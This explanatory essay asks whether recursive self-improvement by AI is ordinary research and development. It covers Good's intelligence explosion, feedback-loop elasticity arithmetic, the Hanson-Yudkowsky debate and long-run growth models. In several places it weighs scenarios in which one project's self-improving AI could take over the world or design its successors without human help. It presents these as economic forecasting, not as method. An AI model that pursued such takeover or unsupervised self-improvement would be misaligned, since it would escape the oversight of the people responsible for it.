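# Is recursive self-improvement ordinary research and development?

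## What recursive self-improvement means and when a feedback loop speeds up

Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems help to make more capable AI systems, which in turn help to make the next ones. Since 2008, economists and AI researchers have argued over whether this process is new or is ordinary research and development. A machine tool company, for example, cuts the parts for its next lathe on the lathes it already sells, so a better lathe also helps it make lathes better. An AI company does something similar when its current model writes the code that trains the next one. Much of this is already routine. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, though people still chose the goals.

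Gradualists expect AI progress to come from many small, widely shared improvements and not from one project's sudden rise. They think a toolmaker and an AI company do much the same thing. Their opponents argue that a better lathe cuts metal faster but people still design its successor, while an AI model takes over parts of the design work and a good enough model could take over all of it. The economist Robin Hanson argued the gradualist side against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in an exchange published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

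### Good's argument of 1965

The idea of a runaway loop goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

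Good's definition supports the claim that such a machine could design a better one. It does not by itself justify the word "unquestionably", because an explosion depends on how quickly each better machine follows the last. Suppose every machine does design work 10 percent faster than its predecessor. If each new design also takes 10 percent more work, the time between generations stays the same. If each takes 20 percent more work, every generation takes about 9 percent longer than the one before, and progress slows even though the designers keep improving. If each takes only 5 percent more, the intervals shrink. Good assumed, without arguing for it, that the difficulty of designing a better machine does not grow faster than the machines' ability to design.

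The philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit in 2010. His "proportionality thesis", which the economist Tom Cunningham quotes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is an empirical claim, so a definition of ultraintelligence cannot settle whether it is true. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues object to Good on this ground in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They argue that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of an input that better AI cannot supply.

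### What people mean by the term

Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, at first applying it to a hypothetical "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. The phrase now has so many meanings that two people can agree that recursive self-improvement is under way but disagree on important points about it. In a 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, sorted the current meanings and found agreement only that the term refers to feedback from a model's capabilities to improvements in models.

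Some people count any such feedback as recursive self-improvement. The METR researchers include in this group Elon Musk, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the discussion forum LessWrong and Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher from OpenAI's founding team. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy counted search engines, code editors and AI coding assistants as part of the same loop because they all help engineers build the next language model. "We've been recursively self-improving and exploding for a long time," he said.

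Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make progress speed up. Nathan Lambert, who trains and writes about language models, set out three conditions in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026). Models must be able to keep improving models, each generation must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and friction must not build up. Lambert thinks AI is already improving AI, but that the process is too lossy to count as recursive self-improvement.

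In the strictest usage, recursive self-improvement requires an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark used the term this way, writing for Anthropic in June 2026, and added, "We are not there yet." A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported on Anthropic's research agenda and used the term for AI that only helps speed up AI research. Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds.

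Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, distinguish between a system getting better at its tasks and a system getting better at producing improvements. They count only the second as recursive self-improvement. By their definition, an AI agent could become a far better programmer through a fixed training procedure without any recursive self-improvement, because the procedure itself did not improve.

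Whether recursive self-improvement is new depends largely on which of these meanings is used. If any feedback counts, the gradualist claim that it is nothing new is true almost by definition. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the loosest meaning could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, such as hammers, which smiths made with other hammers. A claim that broad doesn't help predict how fast AI will improve. The strict meaning makes recursive self-improvement new by definition, since no machine has yet designed its successor unaided, but it also leaves the speed open. A fully automatic laboratory could still slow down if each discovery were much harder than the last, while a laboratory in which people still chose every goal could speed up for years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the term aside and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress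 that keeps speeding up with no growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of computing hardware.

### The quantities in the loop

Economists measure improvement in AI by algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of capability. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an example in a November 2026 video for investors that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed. If a model takes 100 units of computing power to train and researchers make training four times as efficient, they can train the same model with 25 units, or use the full 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that by 2026 such gains had cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700.

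The feedback loop uses computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute builds the final model. Experimental compute tests research ideas, mostly in training runs that never become products. Inference compute runs finished models, including any that a company uses for its own research. A shortage of one kind can stall the loop even when the others are plentiful. For example, a company might have enough inference compute to run a million AI researchers but too little experimental compute to test their ideas. Experiments already use a large share of compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that only 10 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments.

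The remaining tool is elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and everything else stays fixed. The elasticity is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery, and 0.5 if doubling them raises the rate by only 41 percent, because 2 to the power 0.5 is about 1.41. Elasticities multiply along a chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.5 percent more capable, and that a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.8 percent. The loop from efficiency through capability and back to discovery then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

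Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, whether or not any AI takes part, by giving researchers more to build on or by using up the easy ideas. Cunningham and colleagues add this direct effect to the AI loop:

total elasticity = direct effect of past discoveries + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery)

If the direct effect in the invented example is 0.3, the total is 0.7, which means that a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of discovery by 0.7 percent. How the loop develops depends on whether the total is below, at or above 1.

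### Fizzling, steady and accelerating loops

Suppose researchers improve an AI system's efficiency by 10 percent, and each gain leads to another that is a fixed multiple of its size. The gains grow if that multiple is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. The same arithmetic applies to a nuclear chain reaction, a comparison Yudkowsky has drawn for AI.

| Further gain per unit of gain | First five gains | Efficiency after ten rounds (start = 1) |
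|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.3%, 0.6% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.6 |
| 1.2 | 10%, 12%, 14.4%, 17.3%, 20.7% | 9.5 |

With a multiple of 0.5, the gains shrink toward zero and add little more than 20 percent in total, however many rounds there are. With a multiple of 1, every round adds another 10 percent, which is ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest. With a multiple of 1.2, each percentage gain is larger than the one before. After two rounds, the steady loop has reached 1.21 times the starting level and the accelerating loop 1.23 times, so it is hard to tell from a short record of progress which one is running.

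Research continues even when the multiple falls below 1, because people keep working and finding things. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, "fizzling out" means that efficiency keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes one year, with staff and hardware held constant. At a total elasticity of 0.5, the next three doublings take about 1.4, 2 and 2.8 years. At exactly 1, every doubling takes a year. At 1.2, the next three take about 0.87, 0.76 and 0.66 years, and the times keep shrinking, so infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years and efficiency would become infinite on a definite date. Some economists reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of mathematical runaway, while most other writers use it for any very fast rise in capability driven by AI's own research.

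Nothing physical becomes infinite, so an elasticity above 1 would have to fall at some point. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI could produce temporary "growth spurts". If a piece of software runs at half its theoretical best speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast, however quickly the first improvements came. A spurt could still matter a great deal if AI improved a lot before it ended.

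An elasticity can also rise. In the invented example, the total rises from 0.7 to 1.1 if more capable models come to speed up discovery by 1.6 percent instead of 0.8 percent. The loop has the same parts in the same order, but it now accelerates instead of fizzling. The familiarity of a loop therefore does not establish that it is harmless. Closing the loop is not necessarily the decisive event either, since a loop can close and stay at 0.7.

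The test must hold staff and hardware constant because AI companies have been hiring quickly and buying more chips every year, which could speed up progress on its own. If AI does improve faster, researchers still have to work out how much AI itself contributed to the speedup.

### Three claims in one

Gradualists who say that recursive self-improvement is ordinary research and development may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

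They may mean that the feedback loop is not new. Karpathy makes this historical claim in his remarks on search engines and code editors. Hardly anyone disputes it on the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement. It becomes interesting only when combined with the claim that AI's loop is similar enough to the older ones for their record to serve as a guide.

People who call recursive self-improvement ordinary research and development may mean that the loop is too weak to accelerate progress. Whether it is depends on the total elasticity, and history is useful only for estimating that number. Lambert accepts that AI models have become central to their own development but still expects that, in hindsight, progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential. A rough 2026 calibration by Cunningham and colleagues also put the loop below the threshold for acceleration, though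 it found that the loop was getting stronger.

Or they may mean that the gains will spread beyond one project, because ideas get out, rivals copy them and every company depends on suppliers and customers who are improving too. In a 2018 passage that Cunningham reproduces, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that AI might arrive through a breakthrough within a small group, or through a continuous acceleration across a large firm or the wider economy. He called the latter a "slow takeoff", and his test for it was whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, which the world economy has never come near.

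Someone can therefore reject a sudden rise by one project and still expect enormous acceleration, as Hanson did. In 2008 he wrote that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, might come to double in a week to a month. A feedback loop could also be too weak to accelerate while its modest gains stay with the company that made them. Brown told investors that Anthropic's savings in training compute build on one another and are hard for competitors to replicate. If he is right, that counts against the gradualists on this point, whatever the elasticity turns out to be. But he was speaking for a company about to sell shares, which gave him a strong incentive to stress a lasting lead.

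## The gradualist case: firms and toolmakers already improve themselves

Robin Hanson began his side of the 2008 debate with an imaginary business plan unrelated to AI. In "Fund UberTool?", the post that opens the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he notes that companies that make tools also use tools. One type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other, and these links can form a circle. Better lathes, for example, help to make better bearings, which go into better motors, which drive better lathes. If the circle is short and the links are strong, the whole set of tools can improve unusually fast for a while. Hanson calls this a storm of mutual improvement. He writes that most storms soon run out, and that no more than three in human history changed the growth rate of the world economy.

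### A company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist. UberTool, a new company, has found a promising set of tools that aid one another and wants to spend millions improving them. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements secret and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries, or, as Hanson puts it, "take over the world".

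The potential payoff is so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify investing. With invented numbers, an investor who pays $10 million for a share that would be worth $10 trillion if UberTool succeeded would break even at a one-in-a-million chance of success. Hanson asks what it would take to convince the investor that UberTool has even that much of a chance.

The question is awkward for anyone who fears a runaway AI project, because UberTool has most of the features that make such a project sound dangerous. Its tools improve its ability to make tools, it reinvests its gains, and it shares almost nothing. Most investors would still turn it down. If they would be right to refuse, anyone who thinks a small AI project could succeed with the same plan has to explain what that project has that UberTool lacks. Yudkowsky's first answer was that the invention itself would have to be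 big enough, on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, though he thought farming was too low a standard.

### Engelbart's head start

Hanson's real example is Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart's 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking and working. He saw earlier than almost anyone that people could use computer tools to build better ones, and he had a detailed idea of what those tools would look like. He then led a skilled team that pursued the plan for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse seen in public, along with videoconferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text later used on the web.

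If any small group could get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, Engelbart's team looked like a good candidate. It was many years ahead on what Hanson considers the most powerful invention of the century. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concludes in *Friendly Teams* (2008) that the team came nowhere near displacing anyone, and that its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools".

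Hanson thinks most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and that these insights usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools. A mouse, for instance, is of little use until many programmers have written software that makes good use of it, and they learn how to do that by watching people use the software. A small team working in private misses most of that learning. Hanson therefore doesn't think Engelbart failed for lack of a few key ideas, and he doubts that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and watched a demonstration of modern software.

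Engelbart is only one case, and an imperfect match for UberTool, because he never set out to take over the world and he showed his inventions to a large audience instead of hiding them. His career is therefore better evidence about whether good tools make toolmakers much more productive than about whether secrecy helps. The loss of funding also makes the result harder to interpret, since a team without money can't improve anything for long. Hanson could reply that a team with radically productive tools should have had little trouble earning or attracting money. Yudkowsky accepts that Engelbart could not have outpaced the rest of the world, but he thinks this was because the tools left their users' own thinking unchanged.

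### Which changes count as recursive

Yudkowsky listed recursion among his reasons for expecting sudden jumps from a self-improving AI. In his post "Recursion, Magic", he suggested that a computer might give its user a 10 percent advantage on various problems. Hanson asked in the comments whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10 percent more productive than one with 1950 tools, even when the work was creating better computer tools.

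Hanson also objected more generally that many important innovations let people deliberately change something they previously had to accept, and that each new thing they can change gives them new ways to improve everything else. He asked why these innovations didn't count as recursive too: "Why reserve that name only for changes to our mental architecture?" Mental architecture here means the basic machinery with which a mind learns and reasons.

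J. Storrs Hall, who writes about AI and nanotechnology, gives some examples in *Singularity, part 3*, a February 2009 Foresight Institute essay. The scientific method added to what people knew and made them faster at finding out more. Writing, printing and the internet did the same by making knowledge easier to store and pass on. Hall points out that this self-improvement is hard to see in any one person, because people spend much of their lives relearning their culture's existing knowledge and then add a tiny fraction to it. But the culture as a whole has been getting better at learning for thousands of years.

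These examples are good evidence that the feedback loop is old, but they don't show how strong it is, because a tool can save a lot of work without speeding up the invention of the next tool. An office worker with a word processor may write letters twice as fast and still contribute nothing to computer design.

Hanson did not think a name could settle the dispute either. In a comment on a later post in the same exchange, he wrote that people can describe a new thing as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, depending on which features they emphasise. He thought the important question was how closely an AI changing its own design resembles earlier cases in which one kind of growth made others possible.

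### Intelligence as many modules

In 2014, after reading *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Hanson gave his fullest account of why he sees a similarity. Bostrom describes an AI system that passes a "crossover" point, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. Hanson objected that Bostrom took for granted what Hanson calls a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that at first usually loses to a single person with ordinary tools. Within a few weeks or so, it is powerful enough to take over the world.

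For this, the project would have to pass the crossover and also improve its software faster than everyone else combined, and everyone else is already trying hard to improve theirs. If better software helps people write better software, it helps those outside the project nearly as much as those inside. The project could keep its discoveries secret to stop others from building on them, but then it would give up the money it could make by selling them.

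Hanson doubts that any single discovery could make up for this, because he takes intelligence to mean just being good at mental tasks, averaged over many of them. The human brain handles these tasks with a large stock of specialised modules that evolution has refined, and programmers have spent decades building up similar libraries of software modules. Inventing better software is itself a mental task that draws on many modules, so a machine that was much better than people at innovation in general would need much better versions of thousands of them. Hanson thinks this is far more than a project as large as those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

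Suppose, for illustration, that a machine divides its working time equally among 1,000 modules. Doubling the speed of one module makes the whole machine 0.05 percent faster. Even making ten modules instantaneous would speed it up by only about 1 percent. Hanson had made a similar point about physical devices in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). A tractor can have thousands of parts, and each part can depend on dozens of technologies, so even a spectacular improvement in one part usually does little for the tractor. Repeating the same improvement does less each time.

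In the 2014 post, Hanson thinks it is as mistaken to picture one project inventing superintelligence as it would be to picture one blacksmith inventing industry. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard only that industry was coming, that it would be powerful and that it involved iron and coal might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry, then waving it about in the town square and ordering everyone to bow down. Industry actually took thousands of inventions and is spread over thousands of places.

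Hanson doubted that a small project could still win by finding a much better overall design, or a theory of learning that everyone else had missed. In nine years as an AI researcher, until the mid-1990s, he had never seen the choice between reasonable designs make a huge difference; getting many details right mattered more. He also thought that a machine could become much better at learning only by becoming better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning.

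This is the weakest part of Hanson's case. The arithmetic of the 1,000 modules works only if no module improves the others. If one module did the learning for all the rest, improving it would improve the whole machine. Hanson's experience also comes from a period when researchers built much of their AI by hand. Developers now train a single model to do many kinds of work, so a more efficient training method can make it better at many tasks at once. That is closer to having one place to improve intelligence than Hanson expected. His point about small insights could still hold for training methods, if gains in efficiency come from many minor discoveries rather than a few large ones.

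### A machine that has to trade

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, compared self-improving AI with communities instead of single minds. Many AI researchers considered it a fallacy that a program could go on improving itself without limit, because every attempt had stalled at a disappointing level. Hall disagreed, and his best evidence was science. Individual scientists have limited memories, grow old and get set in their ways, but there is no obvious limit to what scientists can learn as a group. Hall reasoned that if people could build a machine as intelligent as a person, they could also build one that worked like the scientific community.

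Hall therefore accepts that open-ended self-improvement is possible, but he thinks a single human-level AI would be a poor starting point. One mind can get stuck on a wrong assumption, whereas a community tries many assumptions and occasionally listens to a maverick. His example is Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against geological orthodoxy. Hall concludes that there would first have to be a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. He expects this to make any takeoff slower than people had imagined.

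In the 2009 essay, Hall argued that a self-improving AI, like any investor, must decide where its limited resources will bring the best return. He estimated that 30,000 people in the United States worked in fields related to AI. He assumed that their combined efforts improved AI as fast as computer chips were improving, which his figures put at about 60 percent a year. A human-level AI working alone would achieve one thirty-thousandth of that, or 0.002 percent a year. Hall concluded that it would improve much faster by working as an accountant and spending its salary on new hardware.

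The result holds even if his estimates are far off. Suppose the AI spent all its resources on improving itself, and the same progress needed only 1 percent as many researchers. Working alone would then bring an improvement of about 0.2 percent a year, compared with 60 percent from buying what others had made. Even if the AI got better at making chips every year, it could not simply wait until it was good enough to manage by itself, because suppliers such as Intel would be improving too. Skill at designing hardware would not change the advice either, since the AI could sell its designs and use the money to buy better software.

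Hall's numbers are very different when there are many AI workers. He imagines all 30,000 researchers resigning, with AI copies replacing them and their salaries used to rent computers for the copies. As hardware and software both improve, the AI workforce slightly more than triples each year, and after ten years it can do the work of about 5 billion people. The Foresight Institute essay presents this as an upper limit, and Hall expects bottlenecks to keep actual growth below it. Even so, the acceleration would be enormous. Hall argues that an AI on its own will improve more slowly than the market around it, not that AI in general will improve slowly.

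This argument works well against a machine that cuts itself off from the economy. It is much weaker against a company that trades and still pulls ahead, for example by buying its chips, selling access to its models and keeping its training methods secret. It also compares one AI with a whole field of researchers, although a rich enough company could run thousands of copies of that AI.

Hall and Hanson both expected a slow loop partly because computers were bad at programming. Hall predicted in 2007 that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Two years later he argued that if automatic programming were easy, human programmers would already have assistants that made them drastically more productive. Hanson wrote in 2014 that people were bad at making software that makes more software. He said software might rival human abilities "in centuries". Claude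 now writes most of Anthropic's new code, so this reason no longer holds. But Hall was right to expect that advances in automatic programming would quickly reach human programmers as tools. AI companies sell their coding assistants to the public, including people building rival models.

### The argument step by step

Hanson and Hall never set out their case as a formal argument, but it can take the following form.

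1. Toolmakers, companies and whole economies have long used what they produce to get better at producing it. This premise is about history, and it supports the claim that the feedback loop is not new.
2. Most bursts of mutual improvement soon ran out. This is also about history. It supports the claim that the loop is too weak to accelerate progress, though Hanson allows for as many as three exceptions.
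3. No small team has suddenly gained great power by improving its own tools in private. This historical premise supports the claim that the gains will not stay inside one project.
4. Intelligence consists of many modules, and a machine needs better versions of thousands of them to become a much better innovator. This premise is about the nature of intelligence. It suggests that any one discovery adds little to the loop, and that no single project can make enough discoveries by itself.
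5. The rest of the world has far more resources than any one project, benefits from nearly the same feedback, and sells things that the project needs. This premise is about economics, and it supports the claim that the gains will not stay inside one project.
6. AI that improves AI is like the earlier loops in the ways that determined how they turned out. This premise is partly about the nature of intelligence, and without it the historical record says nothing about AI.

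Gradualists conclude that a project that starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources is very unlikely to improve its AI so much faster than everyone else that it could take over the world.

The conclusion is about one project, so it leaves open how fast AI as a whole will improve. The historical premises are easier to defend than the claim that AI resembles what came before, because a reader can accept the account of Engelbart and still think that a machine able to redesign how it learns would be a different kind of tool.

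The economic premise also weakens as a project grows. Hanson was arguing against a small team, or a machine built with very little of the world's wealth. A company with a large share of the world's AI researchers and computers has less to gain from everyone else. In Hall's terms, it might be doing much of the market's research itself.

### What Hanson concedes

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), agreed with Hanson that if superintelligence came, it would come gradually and in many places. But he was much more sceptical about AI, and was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible. He said that highly intelligent adults don't seem to make themselves more intelligent, even when they study intelligence for a living, and that processes that feed on themselves eventually level off. Neither point is strong. Developers can change an AI's code and retrain it in ways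 that adults cannot change their own brains. And a process that levels off may do so only after far surpassing human ability.

Hanson, by contrast, accepts much of what worries his opponents. In November 2008 he wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would probably arrive within a century, and that some people should be working out how to make it friendly. In 2014 he wrote that machines would eventually be better than people at nearly all mental tasks and might greatly increase economic growth.

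He also allows that one competitor sometimes does win everything. He notes that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth. He finds a sudden gain by one project easier to imagine with brain emulation, the copying of a particular human brain into software. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, so the first team to get one fully working could jump ahead. He treats long-run trends as only suggestive, and gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that growth would not roughly follow its historical pattern.

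Hanson put the chance that a single AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be more than 10 percent. Even a chance somewhat below 1 percent would justify some precautions against an outcome this serious, so the two could disagree about the odds and still want some of the same research. Hanson's estimate was specifically for AI that programmers write by hand, which he compared with brain emulation. Developers train today's models on data instead, so his estimate does not directly apply to them.

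## Growth modes: the gradualist account of sudden acceleration

Hanson doubts that there will be a single runaway project, but he thinks the whole world economy may speed up abruptly within this century, as it did when people took up farming and again when they built industry. He calculates that if the next jump is as large as the earlier ones, world output could double every few weeks. Hanson uses this history to argue that the gains from a feedback loop will not stay inside one project. But the same history is awkward for gradualists who think such loops are too weak to accelerate progress.

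### Three growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted simple curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. Most of the figures came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred ancient output from population estimates. This works because most people lived near subsistence until the last two centuries, so output rose roughly in line with population. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer estimates, beginning with about 10,000 people two million years ago, for a total of 54 data points.

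He then looked for growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at roughly fixed intervals. His preferred fit, from a May 2000 revision of the paper, has three such modes.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over what came before | Doublings of output during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold | 7.6 |
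| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

There was no economy before foraging, so foraging's speed-up is measured against the growth of animal brains. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years after animals became common. Hanson includes this comparison only as a reference point, because brain size isn't economic output, so only two of the jumps are from one kind of economy to another.

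Hanson explains the jumps by noting that some part of the economy is often growing much faster than the rest. That part almost always slows down as the size of the surrounding economy begins to limit it. Very rarely, it keeps growing at the same rate until it dominates, and the whole economy then grows at that rate. Perhaps a new mode only becomes possible once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why it didn't start earlier.

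In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson ranks fire, writing and computers well below whatever started farming and industry. He also stresses that each switch was fast compared with the pace of the old economy. Farming took over within a few thousand years, whereas foragers had needed about a quarter of a million years to double their numbers. Industry took over within a few centuries, less than one doubling time of the farming economy.

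### Extrapolating to a fourth mode

To estimate the speed of the next mode, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would match one of the earlier ones. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, so the calculation is:

- 329 weeks ÷ 144 (the jump from farming to industry) = 2.3 weeks
- 329 weeks ÷ 152 (from brain growth to foraging) = 2.2 weeks
- 329 weeks ÷ 246 (from foraging to farming) = 1.3 weeks

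Hanson rounds slightly differently and gets 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. He also worked out what the change might look like if people first noticed it in 2041 and output came to double every 2.3 weeks. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

The close agreement among the three answers is misleading, because they all start from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson's fit treats the present as the middle of a slow transition from farming to industry, so the industrial mode in his table is faster than any growth yet seen. His 2008 forecast of a week to a month instead starts from the actual doubling time of about 15 years, with speed-ups of 60-fold and 250-fold. But those speed-ups would reduce 15 years to about three months and three weeks, respectively. Starting from 6.3 years, they would give roughly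 a month and a week.

The answer also depends on the formula for combining the modes. Hanson's preferred formula lets a new mode either replace the old one or work alongside it. A simpler formula adds the modes together, but needs a fourth mode to describe the gradual rise of industry. The two fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 percent, but the simpler one splits the rise of industry into two smaller jumps, of about 15-fold and 4-fold. With those jumps in the sample, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an early announcement of his results, gave a range of one month to four years.

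Hanson tested both versions by using only data up to 1900 to predict growth over the next century. Output actually rose 37-fold. The simpler version predicted a 35-fold rise. The preferred version, which produced the forecast of one to two weeks, predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the midpoint of the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020.

The date of the next transition is even less certain. Hanson noted in 2008 that output had already doubled more often under industry than under foraging or farming, so by that comparison a new mode was overdue. If industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the next mode will begin around 2075.

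In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days. Two or three jumps cannot support a much stronger claim, because they are good evidence that growth rates can change enormously but not of how large the next change will be. Yet even a jump as small as the smallest in either version, about fourfold, would make output double about every four years.

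### Why Hanson expects the gains to spread

Hanson thinks the next jump would require an innovation that affects nearly everything. When he wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, manufacturing made up less than 10 percent of the US economy, so even a miraculous factory would not be enough. Wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could do most human mental work would have a broad enough effect. He thought brain emulation was the most likely way to get them.

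Such a change could be sudden for the world without putting any one project far ahead. Hanson expects a technology to improve faster when more people make and use it, as with Engelbart's tools. He also thinks each transition left latecomers less far behind than the one before, because useful information leaked more easily. Other species could copy very little of what made early humans successful. Foragers could learn farming from their neighbours, although farmers often displaced them instead. By the time of the industrial revolution, a factory owner outside Britain could buy British machines, hire British workers and read about the latest methods.

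This trend rests on very few cases and is less reassuring than it sounds. Britain's methods did spread, but its head start helped it build the largest empire in history. Information would also have to leak much faster in a faster economy. When output doubles every 15 years, a latecomer three months behind the leaders is about 1 percent behind. If output doubles every two weeks, the same delay leaves the latecomer about 90 times smaller. Hanson expects machine minds to decide faster too, so copying might also speed up, but the earlier transitions don't show that it would keep pace with growth.

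### The same history as one curve

Some economists see a single long acceleration where Hanson sees separate modes. Michael Kremer explained it in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) with a feedback loop between population and ideas. An idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it, so one farmer's better plough can eventually help everyone. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce ideas twice as fast. Better technology then feeds more people, who produce still more ideas.

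Kremer assumed that for most of history, population grew until it had used up any gain in food production and people were about as poor as before. If so, the population's growth rate should rise in proportion to its size. His figures roughly fit. The population was about 4 million around 10,000 BC and grew by 0.0045 percent a year. It was 170 million in the year 1, growing by 0.056 percent, and 3 billion in 1960, growing by 2 percent.

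Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas at the end of the ice age cut several regions of the world off from one another. If he was right, the larger regions, which started with more people, should have advanced faster. By 1500 there were 4.85 people per square kilometre in the Old World, 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia. Tasmania was about as thinly populated as Australia but had simpler tools, and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The four regions still inhabited ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, which Kremer calculated had a 1 in 24 chance of happening by luck. The result is suggestive, but differences in climate and in domesticable plants and animals may explain part of the ranking.

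If Kremer is right, a feedback loop with no AI in it accelerated for thousands of years. He can also explain why the acceleration stopped. A population can only grow so fast, and once technology raised output faster than that, people began to get richer. Richer families then had fewer children, so extra output no longer brought a matching number of extra inventors.

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the trend in world population and concluded, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. David Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

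### Roodman's fit

Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a single curve to world output instead of population, allowing for random shocks such as plagues and wars. His figures run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019. In the technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), his preferred estimate is that the growth rate rises with output to the power of 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Expressed as the kind of elasticity used to describe AI's loop, this is about 1.55 for the whole economy, well above the threshold of 1 for acceleration.

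Roodman illustrates the mechanism with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose people reinvest enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills would double output even with the old technology, and technology that is twice as good doubles it again, so output reaches 4. People now have four times as much to reinvest, so at the same rate of reinvestment, every input triples and output rises ninefold, to 36. This spiral does not occur in traditional growth models, where technology improves at a fixed rate however rich the economy becomes.

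Roodman's curve reaches infinity at a median date of 2047. He takes this as a sign that the economy is unstable, not as a forecast. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects some kind of economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, though output would stay finite. But in a version he tried where growth uses up natural resources, the explosion turns into a collapse.

Roodman points out that Hanson's growth modes would lead to a similar outcome if new ones kept arriving. After a mode in which output doubles every two weeks, another 150-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time to about two hours. Hanson expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

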